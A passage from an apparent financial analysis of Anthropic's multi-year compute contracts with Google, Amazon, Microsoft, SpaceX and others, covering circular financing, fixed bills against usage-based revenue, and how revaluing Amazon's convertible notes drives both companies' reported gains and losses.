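| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To mid-2033 | Owed regardless of use, if Microsoft delivers | Yes |
| Lambda | $34.9bn | Not stated | Ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility | No disclosed stake |
| Akamai | $11.6bn | Seven years | Not stated | No disclosed stake |

These amounts total $649.4bn. If Anthropic's $895.4bn includes each in full, about $246bn remains for other suppliers, including the chip maker AMD and presumably many of the companies that provide buildings and power.

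### Minimums owed regardless of use

Anthropic's firmest promises are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and total $276.2bn. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to certain adjustments. For example, if it used only $80bn of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $30bn.

Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, so a fall in demand for Claude would not be grounds for ending one. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft has not delivered the capacity. This exception may matter. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

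The minimum payments average about $16.5bn a year for Google, $11.0bn for Amazon and $6.7bn for Microsoft over the life of each contract. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as the cloud providers deliver more capacity.

### Contracts that either side can end

SpaceX's contracts are large but much easier to cancel. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. There are at least two agreements. One is locked in until January 2027 and another until March 2027, and after that either company can give 90 days' notice to cancel.

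Anthropic could therefore exit both by the end of May 2027. Even at the full $3.1bn a month, it would owe $24.8bn for October 2026 to May 2027, about a fifth of the $120.5bn ceiling.

The terms used to be even looser. In June, SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25bn a month and an initial period of only three months, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Musk wrote on X that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic’s." SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

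SpaceX wanted a short term, which shows that the exit clause can benefit SpaceX as well as Anthropic. The clause favors whichever company has better alternatives when the notice period opens. If computing is still scarce in 2027, SpaceX could take back capacity that serves Anthropic's customers or use the threat of leaving to ask for a higher price, while Anthropic could leave or ask for a lower price if computing is plentiful.

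### Promises that depend on delivery

About $213.8bn of the $895.4bn is under arrangements that a party has the right to terminate or that cannot begin until certain conditions are met. A supplier may first have to find financing, secure a site or get regulatory approval. The table lists Lambda's and Nscale's conditions. AMD's commitment depends on pricing, financing and other terms. Anthropic warns that if its suppliers can no longer get funding, they may deliver capacity late, deliver less or charge more.

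Anthropic cannot cancel all $213.8bn at will. If Lambda secures its site, for example, Anthropic loses one of the conditions that could have released it from paying.

Cape Fear Advisors found that nearly all of this money is due after September 2027, with only $4.3bn expected before then. SpaceX could withdraw by the end of May. If it did, Anthropic would need other capacity at short notice, and most of the conditional projects would probably not be ready.

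The total excludes some expected payments. Anthropic has committed to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125bn to $150bn, depending on the price, how much capacity arrives and how it is deployed. Radar Digital puts the sum of all such estimates at $150bn to $175bn, so about $25bn seems to come from other agreements.

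### Why a single total misleads

Adding these figures together mixes amounts that Anthropic must pay with amounts that it might pay. Kahn wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9bn to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That total is the sum of the three cloud minimums in the October filing and SpaceX's $120.5bn, but $120.5bn is the most that Anthropic would pay SpaceX. The minimum was $269.4bn plus whatever SpaceX was owed for the months before Anthropic could leave.

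The grand total of $895.4bn is uncertain too. It would rise to about $1.07tn if every supplier delivers and the outside estimates come in at the top of their range. It would fall to $681.6bn if all the conditional and terminable arrangements lapse or are cancelled.

Leaving SpaceX early might reduce the lower figure by about another $90bn, depending on how Anthropic counted those contracts. The $213.8bn of conditional money probably excludes them, because SpaceX's bill for June to September 2027, when Anthropic could already have left, would be $12.4bn at the full rate, and only $4.3bn of the conditional money is due by then. Anthropic may have treated the full SpaceX sum as firm, or counted only the months it cannot cancel.

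The contracts could therefore cost Anthropic between about $590bn and $1.07tn, even if it honours all of them. Green's figure of $518bn is below this range. This supports his point about the scale of the spending, although Anthropic has more freedom to reduce it than a single figure suggests.

### How much goes to companies that finance Anthropic?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2bn, or 31% of the $895.4bn. Adding Broadcom, with its notes, brings the supplier-investors' share to $437.4bn, or 49%.

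SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai, which have no disclosed stake in Anthropic, account for up to $212.0bn, or 24%. The remaining 27% goes to recipients or contracts with no amounts given in the published readings. Suppliers that are also investors receive about two-thirds of the money in the table.

These shares are rough because they too combine minimums with ceilings. The supplier-investors' share would rise if Anthropic left SpaceX early or if Google supplied much of the extra TPU capacity. Some of the other suppliers' money also reaches Nvidia, another Anthropic financier, when SpaceX buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also backs Lambda, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026).

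The critics are therefore right that Anthropic's spending is concentrated among its financiers.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

A second worry is that Anthropic buys much of its computing under multi-year contracts, while many of its customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that about $13.1bn of Anthropic's $16.28bn revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage.

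As of June 2026, customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8bn of future revenue. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic expected to pay suppliers $69.8bn over the twelve months from October, more than six times as much. It has to cover the rest with revenue from customers who are free to spend less, or with its own cash.

A fall in revenue does more damage when bills are fixed. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, which left 42 cents for everything else. If revenue fell by 20% and the compute bill stayed the same, Anthropic would earn 80 cents for every dollar it used to earn and still pay 58 for compute. That would leave 22 cents, a cut of almost half. A price war could cause such a drop in revenue even if customers used Claude as much as before.

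By the same arithmetic, Anthropic benefits when its revenue grows faster than its commitments. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. Zinner notes that a year later it spent 55% of revenue, largely because sales had outgrown the capacity it had ordered in advance.

Customers have so far used their freedom mostly to buy more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. That is strong evidence of demand, but it comes from a boom, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the same customers would cut back in a recession or switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, and it already added less revenue in the third quarter ($5.4bn) than in the second ($6.8bn).

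Anthropic has two ways to reduce the mismatch. It can get customers to commit, and increasingly does so by offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts that have minimum spending and cannot be canceled. It can also order computing cautiously. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This is reassuring if the forecasts are good, but Anthropic has very little history from which to estimate how bad a bad year could be.

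### What it costs to wait

Anthropic could avoid much of this risk by renting computing only when it needs it, but that is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, it used $5.0bn of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose 77% from the second quarter, to $9.86bn, while revenue rose 47%, so the expense per dollar of revenue went from 48 cents to 58.

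Anthropic did not publish the price difference, but by a rough calculation, a premium of around 50% for short-term compute would explain the whole increase in compute expense per dollar of revenue. At that premium, the same capacity would have cost $3.3bn under multi-year contracts. Total compute expense would then have been about $8.2bn, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the second quarter. The real premium could be smaller if Anthropic also used more compute for research, or larger if efficiency gains offset part of its effect.

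The expensive compute probably came mostly from SpaceX. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it $5.03bn in the quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that this closely matches Anthropic's $5.0bn. Neither company makes this connection in its filing. If SpaceX was the main source, the contracts that are easiest to leave are also among the most expensive, and Anthropic is paying for flexibility as well as chips.

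Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased facilities come online. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, it secures data center space early but waits to commit to chips until its needs are "more certain," which limits the risk somewhat.

The third quarter supports the case for ordering in advance, but only under the conditions of 2026, when computing was scarce. In a glut, short-term prices could fall below those in the long contracts. A competitor that had waited could then rent chips for less, while Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments into the 2030s.

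## Do suppliers or customers pay for Anthropic's computing?

Customers paid Anthropic enough in the first nine months of 2026 to cover its compute bill, with about $14bn left over for other costs. In 2025 their payments fell short, and investors, some of them suppliers, made up the difference. But Google and Amazon alone invested more in Anthropic in the first half of 2026 than it spent on compute, so critics can still argue that suppliers paid the bill.

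### Revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic took in $16.3bn of revenue in the first half of 2026 and $17.0bn in the third quarter alone. In the table below, the 2026 revenue and operating results come from Rijo's reading of the 2 November amendment. The compute shares for the second and third quarters come from Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

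| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $7.3bn | $1.59 | –$8.1bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | About $3.4bn | About 72 cents | –$1.7bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | About $5.6bn | 48 cents | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58 cents | –$0.6bn |

In the first half of 2025, compute cost about twice as much as Anthropic earned in revenue, so investors would have had to pay about half the bill even if every customer dollar had gone to compute. For 2025 as a whole, they would have had to pay at least $2.7bn, or 37% of the bill. By the same calculation, the minimum investors would have to pay in every quarter of 2026 is zero.

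Kahn gives a different breakdown for the first half of 2026, with $2.4bn for serving customers and $9.7bn for research computing and infrastructure. The total is $12.1bn, or 74% of revenue, which does not match the 55% that Zinner found in the prospectus. The research figure may include costs other than compute. Either way, customers paid more than $12.1bn.

The operating result is what remains of revenue after running costs, before interest, tax and changes in the value of investments and debts. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567m included $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations and about $1.1bn of staff pay in shares. Without these two items, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.5bn. This is the 15% adjusted margin that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, down from 19% in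 the second quarter. Paying staff in shares is a cost to shareholders, but it does not reduce the cash available for compute.

Mowshowitz calculated a positive cash flow of $3.9bn for the first half. That figure must exclude fundraising, since Anthropic's Series H round alone, a sale of shares to private investors, was worth $65bn. Positive cash flow suggests that the business could cover its costs without outside funding, but cash can temporarily run ahead of profit if customers pay early or if a company pays its bills late, in effect borrowing from its suppliers.

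Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised, which implies that it had used only about $10bn of outside money, net, since its founding and that customers had paid for everything else. But some of that cash had arrived only weeks before the half-year ended, so the balance is poor evidence of how Anthropic will use it. By 30 September Anthropic had $146.6bn of liquidity, according to Nolan, but this includes a credit line as well as cash and short-term investments.

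### The circular share

The dispute can be put as a fraction:

circular share = supplier money spent on compute ÷ total spending on compute

Anthropic's computing cost about $9.0bn in the first half of 2026 (55% of $16.3bn). The share paid for with suppliers' money depends on how much they put in, when it arrived and which costs it covered.

Google, under its March agreement, and Amazon, under its April agreement, bought about $15bn of shares in total. Amazon's second purchase, which EconoTimes places in the Series H round, raises the total to about $20bn. Neither figure includes anything Microsoft and Nvidia paid toward the $15bn they pledged.

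Depending on the rule for matching money to bills, the share can be anything from zero to 100%.

| Rule | Working | Circular share |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier money pays for compute first | $20bn is more than $9.0bn | 100% |
| Supplier money pays for compute first, but only from the second quarter | $5.6bn ÷ $9.0bn | About 62% |
| All new money mixes, and every bill draws on the mixture | $20bn ÷ ($16.3bn from customers + $80bn from investors) | About 21% |
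| Customer money pays other costs first, then compute | $0.7bn operating loss ÷ $9.0bn | At most 8% |
| Customer money pays for compute first | $16.3bn is more than $9.0bn | 0% |

The 62% figure depends on when the money arrived. Amazon made both purchases in the second quarter, and Fortune also dates a $5bn investment to after the first quarter. Amazon's new money could therefore have paid for first-quarter compute only if Anthropic paid those bills late. Google's money could have arrived as early as March, but the 62% figure is based on it arriving in the second quarter too. The figure also excludes older supplier money that Anthropic may still have held in January, such as Amazon's notes from 2023 to 2025.

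The timing also makes it less likely that suppliers were rescuing a company that could not pay. Anthropic had its operating loss in the first quarter, but most or all of the $20bn arrived in the second, when it made an operating profit of nearly $1bn.

The 21% figure is the roughest of the five. The $80bn total used for it combines the $65bn round, which includes Amazon's second purchase, with $15bn for the shares Google and Amazon bought under their own agreements. If some of that $15bn was already part of the round, the share is closer to 25%. Counting cash left over from 2025 and other funding rounds would lower the share, and counting payments from Microsoft or Nvidia would raise it.

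A critic who assumes that Anthropic spends supplier money first can argue that suppliers paid for all of its compute in the first nine months of the year. The first-half bill would leave $11bn of the $20bn, enough to cover the third quarter's $9.9bn with about $1bn left over. A defender can argue that customers paid for all of it, because revenue over the same nine months was $33.2bn and compute cost $18.8bn.

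### Why the accounts leave the question open

Cash is interchangeable, so a critic can say that a lab's supplier paid for its compute, a defender can say that its customers did, and both can be describing the same cash correctly. Suppose that Lumen, the fictional lab, receives $10bn from its supplier Northgate and $16bn from customers, then spends $9bn on compute and $8bn on salaries and other costs. It ends the period with $9bn more than it had. If Lumen keeps the two sources of money in separate accounts, the circular share is 100% when it pays for compute from Northgate's money and zero when it pays from customers' money, even though it buys the same compute and ends with the same total balance.

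A more useful question is how much less compute Anthropic would have bought without its suppliers' money. By the count given earlier, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested or pledged about $43bn, excluding Google's investments before 2026. Without that money, Anthropic would still have had roughly $88bn on hand in mid-2026, nearly ten times its compute bill for the half-year, so it did not need its suppliers' money to pay at least that bill.

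This holds only if everyone else would have behaved the same way without the suppliers' money. Other investors may have put money in partly because Amazon and Google had, or because a lab with guaranteed access to chips looked like a safer investment. If so, supplier money mattered more than its size suggests. Also, in early 2025, when compute cost twice Anthropic's revenue, the company could not have grown so fast on customers' money alone, and the models it trained in that period helped produce its 2026 revenue.

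The investments also came with orders from Anthropic. Amazon's funding agreement dates from April 2026, and Anthropic's ten-year spending commitment to Amazon begins in May. Microsoft announced its investment together with Anthropic's order for Azure capacity. A supplier in this position may be investing to win a future contract, even if Anthropic never uses that money to pay for computing. The circular share for one half-year would not measure this.

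More disclosure would narrow the range. Monthly cash balances, with the date of each supplier's investment, would show whether Anthropic was ever short of money just before a supplier invested. A breakdown of Anthropic's payments by supplier would also help, because money that Google invests and Anthropic spends at SpaceX does not come back to Google as sales. The prices would show whether Anthropic pays its investors more for compute than it would pay anyone else, in which case part of their investment amounts to a rebate.

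Broadcom's notes are an exception because Anthropic can use the money only to pay rent to Broadcom. Every dollar it draws would count as circular under any of the rules. Anthropic expected to draw nothing before the listing, so the notes add nothing to the 2026 figures above. If it draws a large amount in 2027, that would be some of the clearest evidence yet for the critics.

### The bills due by September 2027

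EconoTimes reported $70.7bn of contract payments for the twelve months from October 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8bn, so if revenue stopped growing, the payments would exceed it by about $3bn.

Anthropic also spent about $4.6bn in the third quarter on things other than compute, or about $18bn a year at that rate, excluding share awards and the donation charges. Adding the contracts brings the total to about $89bn a year, $21bn more than its revenue would be at the third-quarter rate.

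To close the gap, revenue would have to rise about 11% each quarter for the next four quarters, or about 19% if the other costs doubled. Both rates are fairly modest compared with revenue growth of 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models did poorly relative to OpenAI's, and thinks growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

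Lower prices could limit Anthropic's revenue growth even if usage keeps rising. Nolan noted that price cuts accompanying new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600m. Revenue still rose by $5.4bn, so lower prices offset only about a tenth of the growth from higher usage. That proportion could be much larger in a price war.

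If growth stopped entirely, Anthropic could pay the $21bn from cash. Its liquidity is about seven times that amount, so it could get through the year without selling more shares or drawing on the $77bn that suppliers have conditionally offered.

The compute bill could be higher. Cape Fear Advisors put the longer-term commitments for those twelve months at about $45.8bn and the conditional ones at $4.3bn. That leaves roughly $20bn of the total, which is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX before it could leave both contracts. If the $20bn does represent that minimum, keeping SpaceX's capacity through September 2027 would add as much as $12.4bn, and revenue would have to grow about 17% a quarter to cover the whole bill. Anthropic would presumably keep the capacity only if customers were using it.

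Anthropic's cash would help much less after September 2027. The contracts call for $451.6bn before the end of 2030, and about $381bn of that falls in the three and a quarter years after September 2027, or $117bn a year. If revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter rates, Anthropic would run out of money in 2029. To avoid that without new capital, it would need about twice its present revenue.

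These bills have grown quickly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cited an estimate of $80bn in cloud infrastructure costs through 2029, based on internal projections Anthropic shared while raising money. The contracts now require nearly that much in one year.

Suppliers' money cannot pay for most of Anthropic's computing. The table below compares the most each supplier has committed to provide under its recent agreements, including money already paid, with what Anthropic has promised to spend with that supplier.

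| Supplier | Most it would provide | Anthropic's commitment | Highest possible circular share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $30bn | $121.3bn | 25% |
| Amazon | $25bn | $110.0bn | 23% |
| Microsoft | $5bn | $44.9bn | 11% |
| Broadcom | $42bn | $161.2bn | 26% |
| Total | $102bn | $437.4bn | 23% |

Even if Anthropic met every condition, drew all the money and spent it with the suppliers that provided it, it would have to find the other 77% elsewhere. Broadcom's part is also a loan. In the long run, customers or other investors have to pay for most of the compute, and if customers don't pay enough, whoever provides new capital has to cover the shortfall.

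### Suppliers as customers and resellers

Money also flows from suppliers to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers and charge Anthropic a fee for doing so. Zinner notes that they also buy Claude for their own use and products. If much of Anthropic's revenue were its suppliers' own money, comparing that revenue with its compute costs would prove very little.

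The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud providers rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' reading of the leaked draft. EconoTimes gives 48%, or about $7.8bn, for the first half of 2026. The 48% includes Microsoft, while the 47% covers only Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. The two figures therefore do not show that dependence on Amazon and Google is still growing, and it may have fallen slightly.

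Most of this money seems to come from outside businesses. According to the prospectus wording Rijo quotes, Anthropic signs its own contracts with these businesses and pays each cloud provider a fee. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google bill the customers and pass the money on to Anthropic.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351m in such fees in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales through their platforms. If that rate still applied in the first half of 2026, the fees for those six months came to about $1.3bn. At the same rate, when a manufacturer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon keeps about $16 and Anthropic gets $84. (Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue, a practice that OpenAI disputes.) Anthropic might then spend $55 on compute, some of it from Amazon. That money returns to a supplier, but it came from a manufacturer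 that wanted to use Claude.

The arrangement gives the cloud providers some power over Anthropic's cash. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909m, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays in collection could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer. All three cloud providers sell competing models, and Anthropic also warned that they can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much compute they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

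Suppliers' purchases from Anthropic for their own use are a more serious problem for the calculation, and reporting on the filing gives no total for them. One possible clue is that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550m apiece. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, recalls that when Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $4bn, some investors guessed that its two largest customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns. Nobody has confirmed the guess, and it may not apply to the two customers in the draft.

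If it does, one of Anthropic's largest customers was also a supplier and investor. But Microsoft would have been buying Claude to serve programmers, many of whom pay for Copilot. The spending would be circular only to the extent that Microsoft bought more than those programmers wanted or sold it to them at a loss. A more ordinary risk is that both tools also offer models from Anthropic's competitors, so they could move their users to those models without losing them.

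Anthropic's customer base has become very broad, but a few very large accounts could still provide much of its revenue. By 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Of these, more than 1,900 had spent over $1m, and about 250 had spent over $10m. Those minimum amounts add up to only about $5bn, while Anthropic's revenue over nine months was $33.2bn.

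A customer can be independent of Anthropic's suppliers and still depend on the AI boom. A startup that pays for Claude with venture capital is a real customer, but it may disappear when its investors lose interest. Anthropic does not separate such startups from banks that pay out of their profits in its customer counts. Its revenue is therefore better evidence against circular financing than against a bubble.

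A deliberately harsh test is to count the 48% of first-half revenue that came through the clouds as the suppliers' own money. Customers who bought without going through a cloud still paid Anthropic about $8.5bn, enough to cover about 95% of its $9.0bn compute bill, but Anthropic would have needed investors for nearly all its other costs.

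## How do Anthropic and its partners account for these deals?

Anthropic's suppliers record their investments in Anthropic and their sales to it as separate transactions, and US accounting rules rarely require them to subtract one from the other. Estimates of Anthropic's value also produce very large gains and losses in the accounts, including most of Anthropic's net losses in 2025 and 2026.

### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

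Amazon holds convertible notes issued by Anthropic, which are an asset for Amazon and a debt for Anthropic. Both companies record the notes at fair value, the estimated price they would sell for today.

Suppose Northgate, the fictional cloud company, lends $100m to Lumen, the fictional lab, through a note it can convert into 10 million Lumen shares. The shares are worth $10 each at the time and $30 each a year later. Northgate could now convert its note into $300m of shares, so the note is worth about that much. Lumen has to record the $200m increase in its debt as a loss, even though the increase involved no cash. If its business lost another $5m that year, Lumen reports a net loss of $205m.

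The table continues the example, using the accounting method that Amazon applies to Anthropic.

| Event | Lumen's accounts | Northgate's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate lends $100m | Debt of $100m | Asset of $100m |
| Shares rise from $10 to $30 | Loss of $200m | Gain of $200m, kept out of profit |
| The note turns into shares | The debt disappears, and so do further charges | The $200m gain enters profit |
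| A funding round values the shares at $50 | No loss | Another $200m gain, straight into profit |

In its first-quarter report, Amazon (2026) says it records changes in the notes' value in "other comprehensive income", a part of the accounts that holds certain unrealized gains outside profit. When some notes convert into shares, the gain on them moves into profit. Amazon then adjusts the value of the new shares only when it can observe a new price, usually in a funding round, and records each adjustment as profit or loss.

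Anthropic's loss and Amazon's profit therefore come mostly from different securities. Anthropic's charges come from the notes, and Amazon has yet to report most of its gain on those as profit. Cape Fear Advisors wrote in July that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge", citing a $12.3bn gain that Amazon had just reported. The principle is right for the notes, but that gain came from Amazon's preferred shares.

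That gain is now about $140bn, the difference between Amazon's valuation of the notes and the $6.2bn it lent. If Amazon converted all the notes at that valuation, it would report the whole gain as profit at once, although the conversion would not make it any richer.

### The net losses of 2025 and 2026

| Period | Net loss | Revaluation charge | Operating loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $42bn | About $34bn | $8.1bn | Close to zero |
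| First half of 2026 | $80.7bn | $72.4bn | $0.7bn | About $7.7bn |

The revaluation charge made up about 81% of Anthropic's 2025 loss, based on figures that Dina relayed from Reuters. It made up 90% of the loss for the first half of 2026, based on the research firm PitchBook's estimate in EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). The remaining $7.7bn must have some other cause. Anthropic may have had to revalue other securities too, but that is a guess. *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026), a Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, rounds the charge to $72bn and gives a net loss of $13bn for the first half of 2025.

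The charge for the year had reached $94.3bn by the end of September, which implies about $22bn for the third quarter. Rijo notes that the 2026 interim accounts are unaudited.

OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. According to figures from its 2025 statements that Ed Zitron obtained, it had an operating loss of $20.9bn and a net loss of $60.4bn.

Anthropic's charges are so large because the notes represent about 1.84 billion shares, based on its valuation of them at $130.5bn, or $70.91 a share. Each $1 rise in the estimated share price therefore adds about $1.84bn to its loss. If the notes are still outstanding and the shares fall by $10 in a quarter, Anthropic will instead record a gain of about $18bn, so it could report its highest profit ever in a quarter when its shares crash.

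Mowshowitz dismisses the first-half loss because he considers the notes "already de facto converted." This is a reasonable view of their value, almost all of which comes from the right to receive shares. But the notes are still legally debt, because a cap on Amazon's ownership has kept Amazon from converting them, so the charges will continue until the notes convert or Anthropic repays them.

Calling the loss "paper" also slightly understates it. Amazon lent $6.2bn and now has a claim worth more than twenty times as much, which will dilute other shareholders. The charge measures that dilution. But an investor who already includes Amazon's 1.84 billion shares when valuing each share has accounted for it, and would count it twice by also treating the charge as an operating loss.

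### One set of notes, two prices

Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's filings that Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7bn on 30 September. That is about thirteen times the $18bn Amazon had paid and more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. The position consisted of $146.2bn of notes and $92.5bn of preferred shares.

Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5bn on the same day. The $15.7bn difference is almost as large as Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year.

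| Valuation on 30 September | Price per Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| Amazon's preferred shares, in Amazon's accounts | $56.40 |
| The notes, in Anthropic's accounts | $70.91 |
| The notes, in Amazon's accounts | $79.44 |

For comparison, investors paid $58.90 a share in Anthropic's funding round of May and June, and the company set a price range of $70 to $78 for its listing.

The gap probably arose mainly because the companies disagreed about the share price, on which the notes' value heavily depends. Amazon's estimate takes account of "anticipated securities offerings", so it may have assumed a successful listing. Some difference between a lender's figure and a borrower's is normal, since a borrower has to allow for the risk that it will fail to pay and the two companies may estimate that risk differently, but this probably explains little of the gap.

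Amazon classifies the notes as Level 3 assets, meaning their value depends on inputs that nobody can observe in a market, so two honest estimates can differ a lot. Amazon also had little to gain from a high figure, since increases in the notes' value do not enter its profit. Anthropic's lower figure made its reported loss $15.7bn smaller than Amazon's figure would have, although most investors were ignoring that part of the loss.

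The $56.40 value of the preferred shares is low because accounting rules require Amazon to wait for a new observable price before raising it. If Amazon had valued those shares at the end of September as highly as the notes, which reflect its own estimate of Anthropic's worth, it could have reported about $38bn more profit.

Auditors have to describe the judgments they found hardest to check, but for a newly listed company this requirement starts with its first annual report. Anthropic's prospectus could therefore include audited accounts for 2025 without this description.

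### The gains in Amazon's and Alphabet's profits

Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8bn on Anthropic for the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3bn came from revaluing its preferred shares and $4.5bn from notes that converted. For the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4bn of other income, "primarily" from Anthropic.

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating income | Investment gain | Gain as share of the two combined | Net income |
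|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $23.9bn | $16.8bn | 41% | $30.3bn |
| Second | $27.5bn | $53.4bn | 66% | $62.6bn |
| Third | $28.1bn | $0.04bn | 0.1% | $20.7bn |

The percentages compare the gains with profit before tax, leaving out interest and other small items. As a share of net income, which is after tax, the gains were 55% in the first quarter and 85% in the second. Fortune (2026) seems to have confused the two measures when it wrote that the first-quarter gain was more than half of Amazon's *pre-tax* income.

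The gains make it hard to judge Amazon's growth from its net income. In the second quarter, net income more than tripled from a year earlier, while operating income rose by 43%. In the third quarter, operating income rose by more than 60%, but net income fell slightly. Amazon (2026) attributed the fall mainly to a $9.5bn gain on Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025.

A gain can also appear in a different quarter from the rise in value that caused it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon marked up its preferred shares by $12.3bn, while the notes gained only about $1.3bn after adjusting for those that converted. Amazon had probably included the expected price of Anthropic's next funding round in its December estimate of the notes' value, but it could not revalue the preferred shares until the round took place.

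Fortune attributed $28.7bn, or 46%, of Alphabet's $62.6bn first-quarter profit to revaluing private companies, primarily Anthropic. In the second quarter, Alphabet gained $99.0bn on stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), which does not break the gain down by company.

Alphabet lost $8.66bn on equity securities in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) says the loss reduced net income by $6.7bn. Without it, Alphabet would have earned about $33.2bn instead of $26.5bn. Anthropic was probably not the main cause, because Amazon barely changed the value of its Anthropic shares that quarter. A fall in the value of another holding, such as SpaceX, is more likely.

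### From order to backlog to sales

None of these gains count as sales, which depend only on the service that a cloud company delivers.

Suppose Lumen signs a five-year contract to buy $10bn of compute from Northgate. On that day, Northgate records no sales from the contract and adds $10bn to its backlog, which it discloses in a note to its accounts. In the first year it delivers $1bn of compute, so it records $1bn of sales and its backlog falls to $9bn. If Lumen has paid $1.5bn by then, Northgate records the extra $500m as unearned revenue, a liability, because it still owes Lumen that compute.

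Amazon's backlog on contracts of more than a year was about $364bn at the end of March, with an average remaining life of 5.5 years. Anthropic's new contract in April has a $110.0bn minimum, equal to 30% of that backlog, but it would add less than $110.0bn because it amended an existing contract.

Under US rules, a seller can generally include in its backlog only the period for which both sides are bound, even if the contract runs longer. Most of the $120.5bn that SpaceX could receive should stay out of its backlog until it delivers the capacity, because either side can soon leave the contract.

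Backlog also doesn't guarantee payment. A supplier can treat an agreement as a revenue contract only if it judges that it will probably collect the money, and its own investment in the customer can make the customer better able to pay. The backlog figure doesn't show how much that investment mattered.

### Would any rule subtract the investment?

The main US standard for recording sales is ASC 606, issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Under this standard, a seller that pays its customer has to subtract the payment from its sales, unless the seller receives something distinct in return. If the seller pays more than that thing is worth, it has to subtract the excess.

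A supplier that pays its customer can receive shares in return. Suppose Northgate pays Lumen $10bn for shares worth $9bn, and Lumen orders $10bn of compute from Northgate. The $1bn overpayment is in effect a discount, so Northgate can report only $9bn of sales over the life of the contract. If the shares are worth $10bn, it can report the full $10bn.

David Cahn's view that suppliers' investments work like price cuts therefore matches the rule only when suppliers overpay. It would be hard to show that Amazon overpaid in the May and June 2026 round, because outside investors also bought shares in it.

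From the critics' point of view, the test is seriously limited because it relies on a fair price for the shares, and the best evidence of a fair price is usually what other investors pay. If the whole market overvalues AI companies, the supplier pays an inflated price that still counts as fair, and it has nothing to subtract.

Another part of the standard comes closer to the critics' concern. A seller can record sales from a contract only if it has commercial substance, meaning that the contract is expected to change the seller's future cash flows. Round-tripping would fail this test, but a contract under which Amazon builds and runs data centers for Anthropic easily passes it.

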